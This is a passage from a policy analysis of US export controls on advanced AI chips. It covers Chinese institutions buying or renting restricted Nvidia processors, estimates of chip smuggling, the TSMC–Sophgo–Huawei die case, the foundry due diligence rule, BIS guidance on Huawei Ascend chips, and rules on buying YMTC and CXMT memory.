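The winning supplier, Qiyuan Jiasu, has a lot in common with Sitonholy, a Tianjin server company that BIS listed in April 2024 for acquiring American goods to support China's military modernisation. Radio Free Asia's Mandarin report compared their websites and found that both companies describe themselves in the same words, have their production in the same district of Tianjin and their sales office in the same part of Beijing, and name the same customers in the same order. A commentator on China's AI industry suspected that Qiyuan Jiasu was a new shell for Sitonholy, but the columnist Li Houchen said there was no direct evidence that the same people controlled both.

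He is right to be careful, since one company may have copied the other's website. But a seller who compared the two sites would have had good reason to ask questions. The listing covers Qiyuan Jiasu if it is Sitonholy under a new name, but not if it is a separate company doing business on its own behalf. Even the suspended Affiliates Rule would not cover it if Sitonholy's unlisted shareholders had set it up as a sister company.

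Sitonholy had been an "elite" Nvidia partner, the tier that Aivres holds now. The Wire China, a news site on Chinese business, reported that in 2022 Sitonholy won a 780,000-yuan contract to supply accelerators (chips for AI and other heavy computing) to a unit of the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Nvidia told the site that it had had no ongoing business with Sitonholy for several years. The listing may have helped end Nvidia's direct sales to the company, or those sales may have stopped before the listing.

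### Universities that buy and rent

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft and missiles, and BIS has listed it since 2001. On 21 October 2026 the university published a record of buying two H200s, among Nvidia's most capable chips, for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). Baptista (2026) found this record and 25 other procurement and corporate records from the same year for the Reuters report *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The university's management school bought the chips from a little-known company in the same province, for which Reuters could not find contact details. The university, Nvidia and BIS did not respond to questions.

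CNN counted at least six listed universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them in the previous few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

Northwestern Polytechnical obtained more computing power by renting than by buying. In January, its cybersecurity school awarded two contracts, each to rent a server with eight H200s for seven months at about 441,000 yuan. Each rental provided four times as many chips as the management school bought, for half the money. In April, another institute of the university rented at least 24 A100s, an older Nvidia model, to simulate structures and fluid flow.

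It is unclear where the rented H200s were or how they got there. The US government began to allow some H200 sales to China only that January, case by case, and in March Baptista reported that there had been no confirmed sales. The chips in the January contracts had therefore probably entered China without a licence, or were in a data centre abroad. The new policy did not lift the restrictions on listed institutions, and it requires safeguards against their using the licensed chips remotely, but these safeguards do not cover chips that came in some other way.

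The military also rents computing time. WireScreen, an American company that sells data on Chinese businesses, describes a contract in which the military's logistics force agreed to pay up to 20 million yuan to Paratera, a publicly traded Chinese company. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the hardware stays in a commercial data centre, so there is no shipment to stop. Reuters found one supplier offering H800 chips to another institution at 10 yuan per chip-hour. At that rate, 20 million yuan would rent about 230 chips around the clock for a year.

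### Tenders, awards and deliveries

All these findings come from procurement records. A buyer describes what it wants in a tender, then names in an award a supplier that has agreed to provide the goods at a stated price. Only a delivery or acceptance record would confirm that the goods arrived, and none of the published cases relies on one.

The Jinan notice and the H200 record are both evidence that a contract was awarded. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) stresses that the university's notice does not confirm that the cards were delivered or where they came from. An award is still fairly good evidence of delivery, because Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil the order before they announce the winner, and a reseller that never delivers will not win many more contracts. But a buyer can misjudge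 a supplier, and cards sold as H200s can turn out to be something else.

*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (C4ADS, 2026) examines Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It concludes that universities and research institutes in at least six cities bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). The chips were often one item in a large order, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

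C4ADS lists three of its four published examples as awards. The fourth is a tender from Shanghai Maritime University, with no award yet, for two A800s and ten gaming cards to help run a container terminal remotely. The study counted restricted chips rather than sales to listed buyers. C4ADS reports that most of the institutions have ties to the government and the defence industry, but such ties do not put an institution on the Entity List. The 56 chips are therefore better evidence about the chip controls than about the list.

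The 50 shipments that C4ADS found in trade data, worth about $13.4 million in total, are closer to evidence of delivery, because someone declared those chips as cargo bound for Hong Kong or mainland China. The average shipment was worth about $270,000, several times what most of the universities paid for an order. C4ADS treats the university purchases and the shipments as separate pathways, but some chips may well have been part of both, going from a Southeast Asian exporter to a Chinese reseller and then to a university.

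WireScreen's study is much larger and covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a particular model of accelerator. The A100 appears in 177 records and the H100 in 58. The A800 and H800, slower versions that Nvidia made for China, appear in 70 and 17. The buyers include every major branch of the military and several listed institutions. WireScreen identified 374 suppliers, including large public companies, a company that had switched from food trading to selling processors, and firms with one employee that existed only to bid for a single listed buyer.

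Some of the records describe servers from Chinese brands, such as Inspur and Sugon, with Nvidia chips inside. Similarly, the brand column in the Jinan notice gives the reseller's own brand instead of Nvidia's, so an official who searched the notices for Nvidia's name would miss this order.

The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) explains that the study's records document suppliers agreeing to deliver, not the final delivery. The study's author, John Costello, therefore went further than his evidence when he said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. Some of the purchases were also lawful under the chip controls of the time. The A100 was open to ordinary Chinese buyers until October 2022, and the 70 records for the A800 date from the roughly twelve months when Nvidia could sell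 it to China. Those sales would still have needed a licence if the buyer was a listed institution.

### What the counts leave out

C4ADS's totals are almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents name. Many buyers describe a chip by its performance instead of naming it, and some leave out their own names. The Wire China found that officials had concealed some buyers' names in the official procurement data, which usually indicates a sensitive state-controlled organisation. Private companies don't have to publish tenders, and they probably want far more chips than universities do.

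However, the counts can include the same need twice, because a buyer may publish a failed tender again in another form. The totals are still lower bounds on how many restricted chips Chinese institutions tried to buy. If most awards led to deliveries, they are very probably also lower bounds on how many chips the institutions received.

None of these studies can show how much the listing prevented, because they cannot establish what the same institutions would have bought if BIS had never listed them. Buyers who did not publish a tender because they expected it to fail, or because they had switched to Huawei's chips, do not appear in the records. A drop in the number of tender notices would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean fewer purchases or more discreet ones.

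### Licensed buyers with empty offices

Chips can reach China through resellers and, since January 2026, under licence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, New York Times reporters visited the addresses of two Chinese companies that the US government had approved to buy H200s. They found empty offices, and receptionists there did not know the companies. Executives of the two companies also had links to firms that the United States has sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing the due diligence needed to enforce the licence terms.

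A licence application to BIS gives the stated buyer and end user, their locations, the goods and quantity they want, and the planned use. Officials can check the names against the Entity List and what US intelligence agencies know. But the exporter fills in the form, largely from what the buyer has said. The form does not prove that anyone works at the address, show who really directs the company, or bind a third party who later gets a login to the machines.

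The empty offices don't establish that the two companies were fronts. A buyer may be new, or may exist on paper to buy for a larger group, and the chips would go to a data centre, not an office. The reported approvals also don't show that any chips were delivered. Still, visiting the building is an easy check, and it would have raised the same questions before BIS issued the licences as it did afterwards.

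When an unlisted company seeks a licence to buy an H200, BIS can refuse because of its executives' links to other businesses, whatever the ownership percentages and whether or not the Affiliates Rule is in force. If the goods needed no licence, those links would be at most a red flag. Two cases are too few to tell how carefully BIS reviews other applications.

### Fifty-six chips and several hundred thousand

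The documented purchases are a tiny fraction of the estimated total. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates with 90 percent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025. This unit measures chips by performance, so a weaker chip such as an A100 counts as a fraction of an H100. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

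Epoch AI added up the diverted or missing chips documented in indictments and investigative reporting, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then allowed for undetected smuggling. The low end of its range is therefore close to the documented amount, and the rest depends on how much smuggling one thinks investigators missed. According to Epoch AI, the documented amount equals about a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself. That implies a legal and domestic supply of roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and a smuggled share of between a fifth and more than half of China's total.

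According to The Wire China, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 American chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and that they provided up to 40 percent of the computing power used to train AI models. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) warns that existing laws make detailed data on smuggling difficult to collect. CNAS's estimate covers a different period from Epoch AI's and counts chips rather than performance, so the higher figure does not by itself mean that smuggling grew.

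The 56 chips in the C4ADS contracts come to about one in 5,000 of even Epoch AI's lowest estimate. Both numbers can be right, because C4ADS counted small purchases by public institutions that publish their contracts, while most of the evidence behind the larger estimate concerns bulk trade. In a single case, US prosecutors allege the smuggling of $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, according to Tom's Hardware. Listed universities seem to be minor customers in this market, which would continue if they all stopped buying.

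### Whether friction is a success

Nvidia argues that such small numbers are little cause for concern. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and that China has plenty of domestic chips for its military. The company also called it silly to suggest that the Chinese military relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". Supporters of the controls could also cite the small numbers, as evidence that the controls hinder listed buyers. If those buyers have to pay more, buy a few chips at a time from obscure dealers and do without the manufacturer's support, the controls are having an effect even though some chips get through.

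Some evidence supports this. WireScreen found failed tenders and supplier shortages, and Costello told The New York Times that the controls had forced the military to compromise and slowed it down. Some buyers lowered their technical requirements.

The evidence on prices is weaker. The awards that Baptista found work out as follows:

| Buyer | Chips | Total (yuan) | Per chip (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
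| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200 | 874,700 | 437,350 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100 | 769,800 | 256,600 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800 | 489,000 | 122,250 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100 | 344,000 | 86,000 |
| A public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100 | 484,800 | 80,800 |

These figures don't show how much of the price is due to the controls, let alone to a listing. The notices don't separate the cost of the chip from tax, installation or a warranty. To measure the effect of a listing, one would compare the prices that a listed and an unlisted university paid for the same chip in the same month, but nobody has published such a comparison. The DGX Spark would be ideal for this because only the listing restricts its sale in China, but the Jinan notice gives a single price for unknown quantities of two different products.

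Small orders also don't necessarily show that buyers are unable to get more chips. A management school that buys two H200s may not want 2,000, and university departments in other countries also buy hardware in small numbers. Two chips are useless for training the largest models but enough for many research projects, and renting can provide some of the extra computing power. Some orders are also large. The National University of Defense Technology, which BIS listed in 2015, awarded a contract for a cluster of 474 machines at 396 million yuan (about $55 million), according to WireScreen. The university's announcement does not give the number or make of the chips, but a cluster of that size is unlikely to use only a few dozen second-hand processors.

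Buyers plausibly lose support, since resellers without Nvidia's authorisation can hardly offer its full service. Procurement notices rarely record what happens when a machine breaks, so how much this hurts buyers is unknown. Beijing is also partly responsible for the low volumes, because it has told customs officers to intercept H200s and the RTX 5090 D v2 to help Chinese chipmakers.

The clearest evidence that controls slowed a listed buyer comes from the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute of the Cyberspace Force. Some of its bids for American AI hardware were never completed, and it had to publish them again in another form. The New York Times reports that the institute seemed to have more trouble getting chips after Washington imposed export controls in 2022 and 2023, and Costello estimates that the military took about a year to adapt. BIS had listed the institute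 in 2019, but its difficulties increased only when the United States began to restrict the chips themselves for every buyer in China, which cut off the stock that its resellers had been able to buy legally.

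## Huawei's Ascend processors and the attempt to restrict use of the chip itself

Chinese buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips can turn to Ascend, a line of AI processors from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics group. Huawei is on the Entity List, but an ordinary listing does little to limit the foreign manufacture of its chips or their use. The US government has tried to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei and, since May 2025, has also tried to discourage anyone, anywhere, from using the finished processors.

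### From 69 names to 153

BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates in May 2019. It added 46 more affiliates that August and another 38 in August 2020, which brought the total to 153, according to BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). The last 38 included 22 with "Huawei Cloud" in their names and 12 "OpenLabs" in cities from Cairo to Bangkok.

The End-User Review Committee listed those 38 companies because of their tie to Huawei, without accusing them of any particular wrongdoing. BIS wrote that otherwise "Huawei would seek to use them to evade the restrictions". It used much the same reasoning for the Affiliates Rule five years later, but in 2020 it still had to list affiliates individually. Huawei Cloud Chile was not listed until 15 months after its parent. If it was a separate company acting for itself, it could buy American servers during that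 period on the same terms as any other Chilean firm.

The August 2020 rule also ended a temporary licence that had let suppliers support existing Huawei networks and phones. Telecommunications companies had asked BIS to keep it. The Rural Wireless Association told BIS that as many as a quarter of rural American carriers still ran Huawei equipment. BIS kept only the part that covered cybersecurity research, which made existing Huawei equipment harder to maintain.

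### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US control

Huawei designs chips and relies on other companies to make them. One of these was TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan is not an American product, so a listing alone would usually not cover it.

In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, but broadly only for chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei could still buy a similar chip that another company had designed. In August BIS removed the design condition. Since then, TSMC has had to work through three steps:

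1. **How TSMC makes the chip.** The test is the usual one for the foreign direct product rule, based on the US technology, software and equipment behind the chip. BIS treats equipment of the specified types as essential if TSMC uses it at any stage of production, including inspection and testing, so a single machine may be enough.
2. **Whether Huawei is involved.** Huawei may be a party to the transaction, or TSMC may know that the chip will go into, or help to make, a product that Huawei makes, buys or orders.
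3. **What follows.** If both conditions hold, the chip is subject to the EAR and TSMC needs a US licence to ship it, even to another company in Taiwan. BIS presumes denial, except for chips that can support only telecoms equipment older than 5G, which it reviews case by case.

US law can apply to the chip even if no American company ever handles it, because the factory's machines are based on American technology. TSMC has more practical reasons to comply, since it needs those machines and sells to American customers.

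The second step is the weak one. A company asked BIS in its comments, "How can we possibly delve that deeply into the supply chains" of customers and suppliers? BIS replied by pointing to its definition of knowledge and its guidance on checking customers. A customer willing to lie about its plans could therefore defeat the rule, unless something else made the foundry suspicious. (A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.)

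### The die that matched Sophgo's order

The Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2, in 2024. The card's Ascend 910B processor contained a die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) from TSMC, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. An AI processor may combine several dies with memory in one package.

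A TSMC die in a Huawei product was not by itself evidence of a violation, because Huawei could have been using up stock from before mid-September 2020, when TSMC says it stopped supplying the company. The more damaging evidence is that the die matched a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the Entity List at the time. The House Select Committee on China (2026), in a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, dates the supply to 2023 and 2024, at least two years after TSMC's last acknowledged deliveries to Huawei.

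Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND estimates that TSMC made nearly three million dies of the matching design and that they probably ended up with Huawei (Reuters, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, Claims Journal, 2025). Moolenaar's letter, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, values Sophgo's wafers at roughly $500 million. Together the two estimates imply a price of about $170 a die.

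In October 2024, Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. Huawei denied ever bringing the Ascend 910B to market, which is hard to reconcile with the card that TechInsights dismantled. TSMC's statement that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020 may be accurate if it refers only to direct sales.

The match is strong evidence of where the dies came from, much stronger than a customs description or a procurement notice, but weaker evidence of how they reached Huawei. Sophgo could in principle have sold them to a third company without knowing where they would go. But a designer that orders millions of expensive chips normally knows who wants them, and Moolenaar goes further, calling Sophgo a front company for Huawei.

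Sophgo resembled the independent reseller in the four-buyer example, except that it posed as the chip's designer. A supplier screening names would have found nothing. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, a foundry cannot tell from a design who developed it or who will use it. The design should still have raised questions, because it had tens of billions of transistors and must have cost a great deal to develop, yet it came from a little-known company with ties to a maker of bitcoin-mining hardware.

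Heim argues that the design was plainly for AI, so TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China. On that view, the chip controls applied whether or not Sophgo was a front, and regardless of what TSMC knew about Huawei.

After the teardown, TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced chips to China if they could be used for AI. BIS listed Sophgo in January 2025, about three months after the discovery became public. This was quick compared with the 17 months between Megaspeed's inspection and its listing, but too late to affect the dies Huawei already had.

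### What TSMC might have to pay

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. That is consistent with the published figure of $500 million for the transactions, since the regulations allow a fine of up to twice their value. Commerce usually begins such a case with a proposed charging letter, which sets out the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond, but it had taken no public action against TSMC by then. Sixteen months later, Moolenaar still described the penalty as "potential".

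Settled cases suggest the eventual figure could be much lower. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) describes a settlement at the legal maximum, over 56 shipments of chip-making equipment. Morales's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (2026) describes far milder treatment of the German engineering company Bosch.

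| Company | Year of settlement | Listed customer | Value of sales | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 2023 | Huawei | Over $1.1 billion | $300 million | About 27% |
| Applied Materials | 2026 | SMIC | About $126 million | Over $252 million | About 200% |
| Bosch | 2026 | Huawei | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |

TSMC would pay about $136 million for $500 million of wafers at Seagate's penalty rate, and $250 million at Bosch's. Bosch also avoided criminal prosecution because it cooperated, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. TSMC says it is also cooperating. It has unusual bargaining power as well, because it announced a further $100 billion of US investment in March 2025.

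The maximum legal fine depends on what the customer paid, not on what the finished processors are worth to Huawei or how long Huawei would have needed to obtain the same silicon elsewhere. A fine can make foundries more careful with the next customer, but it doesn't recover the dies.

### Presuming that a chip is restricted

BIS responded to the Sophgo case with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, which took effect in January 2025 and changed who has to establish what a chip can do.

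Until then, foundries had relied heavily on what customers told them. In October 2023, BIS had issued a red flag for products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, stacked memory placed beside an AI processor. BIS now acknowledged that a chip with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die just below the red flag's threshold and have another company package it into a much more powerful product. A contract could also forbid the foundry from examining the design file, and even with the file, the foundry might not be able to work out the chip's performance.

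The foundry therefore has to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI processor. In Moolenaar's account, this covers chips made with processes in the 14- to 16-nanometre class or below, which includes many chips that have nothing to do with AI. As BIS first wrote the rule, the foundry needed a licence to send such a chip anywhere in the world, unless it could use one of three routes:

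- **An approved designer.** BIS and other agencies vetted and named 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek.
- **An authorised designer.** This is a company with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, and no ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It must give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
- **An approved packager.** One of 24 named companies attests that the finished product has few enough transistors to fall outside the presumption.

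TSMC is on the list of approved packagers, so BIS evidently trusted the company's technical measurements even while investigating how it had vetted a customer.

The authorised route was less strict at first, but from 13 April 2026 a designer had to apply for approved status to use it, and the authorisation lasted only 180 days from the application. Foundries also had to report each authorised designer's products and quantities to BIS every quarter, along with a questionnaire about the customer. The questions include whether a freight forwarder is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If the foundry cannot explain a "yes", BIS treats it as a red flag.

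Under this rule, Sophgo's own description of its chip would have carried very little weight, because a Chinese company could not be an approved or authorised designer. TSMC would have needed an approved packager's count or a licence. BIS could also work with a small number of companies, because few factories in the world can make these chips. Questioning a handful of foundries about their customers is much easier than questioning thousands of resellers about theirs.

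A front company with an address outside China would be harder to catch because the foundry would have to discover who owned it, the same difficulty sellers faced under the Affiliates Rule. TSMC stopped working with PowerAIR, a Singapore company, in early 2025 after an internal investigation. A foundry can evidently act on its own suspicions, although TSMC's decision does not establish that PowerAIR was a front.

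### Fewer routes after November 2026

For well over a year it was unclear how far the foundry rule still applied. Its worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued the same month. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry could then argue that it no longer needed to obtain a licence or carry out the checks before sending unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer outside China.

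Moolenaar asked BIS in August 2026 to rule this interpretation out. As far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries were still following the rule. He also asked whether BIS had found any diversion of chips where a foundry had not followed it. Alper, reporting for Reuters that month, received no response from Commerce or TSMC.

BIS settled much of the question in its November 2026 rule, which mainly covers remote access and sales to particular countries. The rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption about advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. The remaining ways depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS aimed the change at designers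 in places where AI chips now need a licence.

The Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* that the main loss is the approved packager's route, which foundries had used as a fast track for designers in third countries. It says the aim is to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies abroad, and reports fears that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms will lose business.

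The change makes sense because a packager counts transistors and has no particular reason to know who really ordered the chip. If a Chinese company ordered through a shell in Singapore, an honest packager could describe the chip accurately without revealing the real buyer. But the change also burdens genuine small designers in the same countries, which may now need BIS's approval before a foundry can make a chip unrelated to AI.

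### Why a chip's history can affect everyone who handles it

The foundry rule applies only to chips not yet delivered, so it does not cover the millions of dies that Huawei probably already has. BIS turned to General Prohibition 10 for finished processors.

The prohibition bars a person who knows of a past or coming violation involving an item subject to the EAR from doing almost anything with that item, including buying, selling, financing, storing, transporting, using or servicing it. The text, quoted in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025), doesn't limit the number of later owners or require them to have taken part in the original violation.

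Suppose a factory makes an Ascend processor without a required licence, and Huawei sells it to a distributor. The distributor resells it to a data centre, which borrows from a bank to pay for it and hires a repair company to maintain it. In an ordinary trade, these later companies might not have needed licences for their own roles. But if they know about the original violation, the distributor cannot legally sell the processor, the data centre cannot use it, the bank cannot finance it, and the repair company cannot service it.

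For most of its history, the prohibition mattered mainly to companies that discovered their own mistakes. A company that had exported a machine unlawfully could not keep supporting it without a waiver from BIS. Lichtenbaum, who previously ran export administration at Commerce, traces a change to 2022, when BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in violation of US controls. Anyone who then refuelled or repaired a listed aircraft would struggle to claim ignorance.

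BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, dated 13 May 2025, applied the same method to Chinese AI chips. It names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. It covers any chip above the performance threshold whose designer is in China, has its headquarters there, or has an ultimate parent there, even if the designer is not on the Entity List. This includes chips that Chinese companies have made in China, since the factories there probably use American technology or equipment too.

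BIS argues that the designer of such a chip probably used American software, or the factory probably used equipment derived from American technology, or both. The designer then probably needed a US licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory probably needed another to send back the chip. If Huawei or another firm with footnote 1 or 4 in its entry took part, that would be a further reason for a licence. BIS concludes that, unless the companies obtained the licences, there was probably a violation at some stage.

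The remaining condition is knowledge, which publication of the guidance itself supplies. Awareness of a high probability is enough, and BIS has now told the whole industry that the probability is high, so a buyer who has read the guidance can hardly claim to have been unaware of it.

BIS advises buyers to confirm with their supplier that licences exist for both the production technology and the chip. A supplier of Ascend processors is unlikely to have them, because BIS presumes denial for Huawei. The listing alone does not ban buying or using these processors, but in practice the presumption of denial works much like a ban. BIS made an exception for anyone who obtains a chip only to test or dismantle it, as TechInsights did.

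The factual presumption is reasonable for Huawei's processors but less secure when applied to every advanced Chinese chip, because it depends on the software and machines used to produce each one. If Chinese factories replaced enough of their American technology, BIS would have to show that the foreign direct product rule still covered their chips.

BIS officials have also interpreted the prohibition very broadly in conversations with industry groups. They said a company could face enforcement for supplying any component to a third party that would build it into a server with one of these chips, or for providing software updates that support the chip's use. Lichtenbaum considers the legal basis unclear, because a company that sells a power supply is arguably not using or servicing the processor beside it. This objection is persuasive for ordinary components but weaker for software written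 specifically to make an Ascend chip run.

### A softer sentence and a threat from Beijing

The Commerce Department's original announcement went further than the guidance, describing the use of Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" as a violation of US export controls. Within days, the department changed the wording to refer to the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models, The Japan Times reported.

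The later wording fits the regulation better. A chip might be covered by a licence, or a user might not have the required knowledge, so Commerce could not correctly say that every use was a violation. But BIS kept the presumption against the three Ascend models, and its guidance still mentions fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges.

China's commerce ministry made a similar point on 19 May 2025, when its spokesperson said that the United States had revised the language but left the substance of the restrictions unchanged, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The ministry was largely right about this. It also complained that the guidance distorts competition and accused Washington of undermining the two governments' recent trade talks in Geneva.

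Two days later the ministry threatened legal action against anyone who enforces the US restrictions on Huawei's AI chips, according to *Tensions flare between the US and China over Huawei’s AI chips*, which cites Bloomberg. A company with business in both countries could face American penalties for using an Ascend processor and Chinese penalties for refusing to use one. It could reduce the risk of Chinese penalties by choosing Nvidia and giving price or software as its reason. That would be harder for a Chinese subsidiary that cancels an existing Ascend order just after its American lawyers read the guidance.

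### Users with no American business

BIS addressed its guidance to companies and people everywhere, but its power over them varies widely. Bosch, a German company, paid a penalty over sales to Huawei. Large multinationals usually have American subsidiaries, customers or bank accounts, so their lawyers have good reason to keep Ascend chips out of their data centres even if BIS never opens a case.

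Bosch, Seagate and Applied Materials settled over goods they had supplied to a listed firm. A case against a foreign company for using an Ascend processor would be harder to bring. BIS would have to find the processor, connect it to someone else's violation, and establish what the user knew. In an ordinary export case, a supplier's shipping records can contain most of the evidence, but Huawei and its factories hold most of the evidence about an Ascend chip's origins.

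A Malaysian cloud company with no assets in the United States could ignore a fine. BIS could still put it on the Entity List or cut off its export privileges, which would make it hard for the company to buy American processors, networking equipment and software. That threat is serious for a company that rents out Nvidia chips, but less so for one that has already committed to Huawei's hardware. Each American restriction that makes Nvidia chips harder to get also leaves such a company with less to lose.

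Chinese companies with only domestic business have the least reason to comply with the guidance. They already need a licence for advanced American chips, many of their suppliers are on the Entity List, and their own government opposes compliance. American officials also cannot freely inspect Chinese data centres for Ascend cards. The guidance is therefore unlikely to prevent the use of these processors in China, where Washington most wants to limit AI computing.

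The aircraft precedent is not very encouraging for BIS either. BIS could identify hundreds of aircraft, and other people could see them land. An airline also needs fuel, parts and maintenance when it flies abroad, often from companies that fear American penalties. BIS claimed that denying such services had "effectively grounded" the listed aircraft's international flights from Russia. An Ascend processor, by contrast, can stay in one rack for its whole working life, with Huawei providing repairs and software.

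BIS may not need many prosecutions to affect Ascend sales outside China, because a bank can refuse to finance an Ascend data centre, or an insurer can ask for legal assurances that the operator cannot give. A fall in Huawei's foreign sales would not by itself show that the guidance worked, since Huawei might be keeping scarce processors for customers at home.

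## YMTC and CXMT memory: buying chips made by a restricted firm

BIS's guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips covers AI processors above a performance threshold, but not ordinary memory. Every AI server also needs a lot of memory, and two Chinese companies make it on a large scale. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) makes NAND flash, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes DRAM, the working memory a processor uses while it runs. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026).

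The US government treats the two companies differently in one respect and alike in several others. In late 2026 their positions were as follows:

| | YMTC | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Listed since December 2022 | Not listed |
| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | On it | On it, and suing to get off |
| Named in the federal purchasing ban that starts in December 2027 | Yes | Yes |
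| May a private American company buy its standard chips? | Yes | Yes |

CXMT is not on the Entity List, although BIS has been asked to add it. In May 2025 a letter published by Senator Schumer's office (2025) asked BIS to list the company and apply the foreign direct product rule to it. The letter stressed CXMT's progress on high-bandwidth memory for AI processors and cited estimates that it was three years behind the leaders. On 12 November 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to bar CXMT from the US market and deny it American technology, according to Reuters' *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market* (2026). Eleven days later, BIS made its next additions to the list, which were the seven companies in the Megaspeed case.

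### What a buyer may send back

The Entity List restricts only what is supplied to a listed company, so customers can still buy from YMTC even though it is listed. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The US told Apple not to buy Chinese memory chips* that Apple can buy off-the-shelf memory from both YMTC and CXMT and negotiate the price. The legal risk comes from what a customer provides to the chipmaker other than payment.

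Before a device maker puts a memory chip into millions of products, its engineers have to qualify it. They test samples for speed, heat and early failure, and they often tell the manufacturer what to change. Suppose an American company does this with YMTC flash:

- It receives samples from YMTC and tests them in its own laboratory. YMTC has received nothing, so the listing does not apply.
- It sends YMTC unpublished design data, or test software, so that YMTC can adapt the chip. This is an export of technology or software to a listed firm and needs a licence.
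- It lends YMTC an American test machine. This needs a licence too.
- It posts the faulty samples back from California. Oddly, this probably needs a licence as well, because the EAR cover even a Chinese chip while it is in the United States.

Published information is outside the EAR, which helps memory buyers because much of what a DRAM maker needs to know about its customer's requirements is in public standards from JEDEC, an industry body. A company that wants a customised part has to share more, but Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, told The Wall Street Journal that "there isn't a lot of customization" in the memory Apple uses. Stanciuc concludes that no step in the purchase therefore requires a licence that Commerce could refuse. That seems right for a standard part, although a large buyer's engineers will eventually want to discuss defects and would have to be careful about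 what technical information they share.

Stanciuc also writes that an American company needs a licence before sharing product information with either firm. This follows from YMTC's listing, at least for unpublished information subject to the EAR, but CXMT isn't listed. For CXMT, Stanciuc may be relying on a separate EAR rule that requires a licence for many items going to Chinese plants that make advanced memory, whoever owns them. Whether that rule applies would depend on the information and the plant, so the claim is less certain for CXMT than for YMTC.

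Even if the buyer and seller exchange no technology, a purchase could violate General Prohibition 10 if the chips were subject to the EAR and the buyer knew of an earlier violation. But BIS's presumption about Ascend does not extend to ordinary memory, so someone would have to show that a violation occurred for the particular chips.

### The shortage and Apple's request

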